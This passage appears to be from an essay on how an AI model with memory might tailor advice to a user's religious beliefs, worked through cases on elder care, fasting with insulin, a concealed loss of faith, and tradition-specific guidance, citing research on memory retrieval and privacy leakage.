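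Tailoring advice openly, and only to beliefs the user has stated, fits best with what people say they prefer. Under this rule, the assistant would give the care-home user a general answer, because that user has stated no belief. If the user had written "I'm Muslim and I feel I'd be failing him", the assistant would discuss what Muslims believe children owe their parents. But users may not know that they need to state a belief, and they may no longer hold one they stated earlier or may have mentioned it for an unrelated purpose.

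The six questions lead to a combination of these rules. In the care-home case, the assistant inferred the belief from stored meal plans and can't be sure it is relevant. Silent tailoring would change the substance of the advice, and the user couldn't see or correct the guess. The assistant should therefore ignore the meal plans.

The assistant should answer the question straight away, starting with what the father needs and wants, and treat a care home, paid help at home and shared family care as real options. It should add that some families see caring for a parent at home as a religious or moral duty, while others think good professional care fulfils that duty. It can then offer more specific advice if the user wants it to consider particular commitments. Everyone who asks the question would get this answer, so the assistant doesn't need to guess the user's commitments.

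If the user replies that they are Muslim, the assistant can discuss how Muslims have argued for each option and suggest talking to an imam they trust. It should still include the care home as an option, and if the father needs nursing that the family can't provide, it should say so plainly. It should use the information about the user's religion only in that conversation, unless the user asks it to remember.

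### Fasting with diabetes

Suppose a user tells the assistant that she takes insulin, and months later asks for a month-long meal plan with no food or drink between dawn and sunset. The assistant should immediately use what it remembers about her insulin. Insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low when someone doesn't eat, and a long fast can also cause dehydration. She should talk to her doctor before she starts, because she may need to change her doses or avoid fasting altogether.

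This warning follows from two facts she has stated, the insulin and the fast, and not from her religion. It would be the same if she were fasting to lose weight. A memory system that searched by similarity, like those LUCid tested, might miss her mention of insulin.

Religion becomes relevant if the user feels obliged to fast. Islam exempts people whose health would suffer from fasting, and knowing this could make it easier for her to follow medical advice. The assistant can mention the exemption conditionally: "If this is for Ramadan, people who are ill are generally exempt, and an imam can advise you on making up the days." If she is fasting for another reason, the sentence takes only a few seconds to read. Asking about her religion first would delay the health warning for no benefit.

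### A loss of faith kept from the family

Suppose a user has stopped believing in God but still goes to church with his parents, who don't know. Years of messages about Bible readings and choir practice suggest he is devout. If the assistant relies on them, it may tell him to pray when he asks for help with depression.

Correcting a wrong inference about religion, the usual remedy, could be more dangerous for a user than leaving it in place. A user who needs to hide his atheism, for example, would create a record of it by changing his label from "Christian" to "atheist". He should be able to tell the assistant to leave religion out of its advice without giving a reason or choosing a new label.

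Showing users how advice is tailored also carries a risk. If a user shares a tablet with his mother, a message saying "Because you've left the church..." could expose him. The assistant should explain how it used his beliefs when he asks, and otherwise avoid displaying them. It should also be easy for him to have a conversation that the product doesn't remember.

The greatest danger may come when the assistant writes to his family for him. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that if each message has a probability *p* of revealing a fact, the chance of at least one leak in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even a 1% chance of revealing his secret in each message would add up to about a 63% chance over 100 messages.

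Suppose his mother asks whether he is coming to Mass at Easter. The assistant could leave out the reason he isn't, give a vague one such as "I'm going through some changes", or invent one, such as a work shift. Xiao and colleagues compared these three strategies in 792 imagined situations, using seven models, and included follow-up questions from the other person. Invented reasons scored best on a combined measure of privacy and usefulness. Vague ones scored worst, even below replies written without regard for privacy, because they tended to fail when the follow-up questions came.

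But that measure doesn't count the lie as a drawback. Many people would rather say nothing than deceive their mother, and he may plan to tell her the truth one day. The assistant should start with a reply that gives no reason and let him decide whether to offer an excuse.

### "As my tradition would see it"

When a user asks how their tradition would see a decision, they are telling the assistant that the tradition is relevant and asking it to tailor the substance of its answer. If the assistant doesn't know which tradition they mean, it should ask, since a wrong guess would make the answer useless and the user can reply in a word.

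If the user said in January that she was Catholic, the assistant can use that and say how it knows: "I'll answer from a Catholic point of view, since you mentioned in January that you're Catholic." A user who has since joined another church can then correct the assistant before reading on. If the only evidence is a request for fish recipes during Lent, the assistant should ask.

The assistant should then describe the tradition accurately, including its disagreements and any arguments against what the user hopes to do. It should also separate the tradition's teachings from its own recommendations, because a person can want to understand a teaching without having decided to follow it.

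Advice from some traditions could put the user in danger. If a woman whose husband hits her asks how her church would view leaving him, the assistant can report that some of the church's ministers would urge her to stay and that others believe violence justifies leaving. It shouldn't make the church sound more liberal than it is. It should also tell her how to get help and make a safety plan, because she is in danger whatever her church's view.
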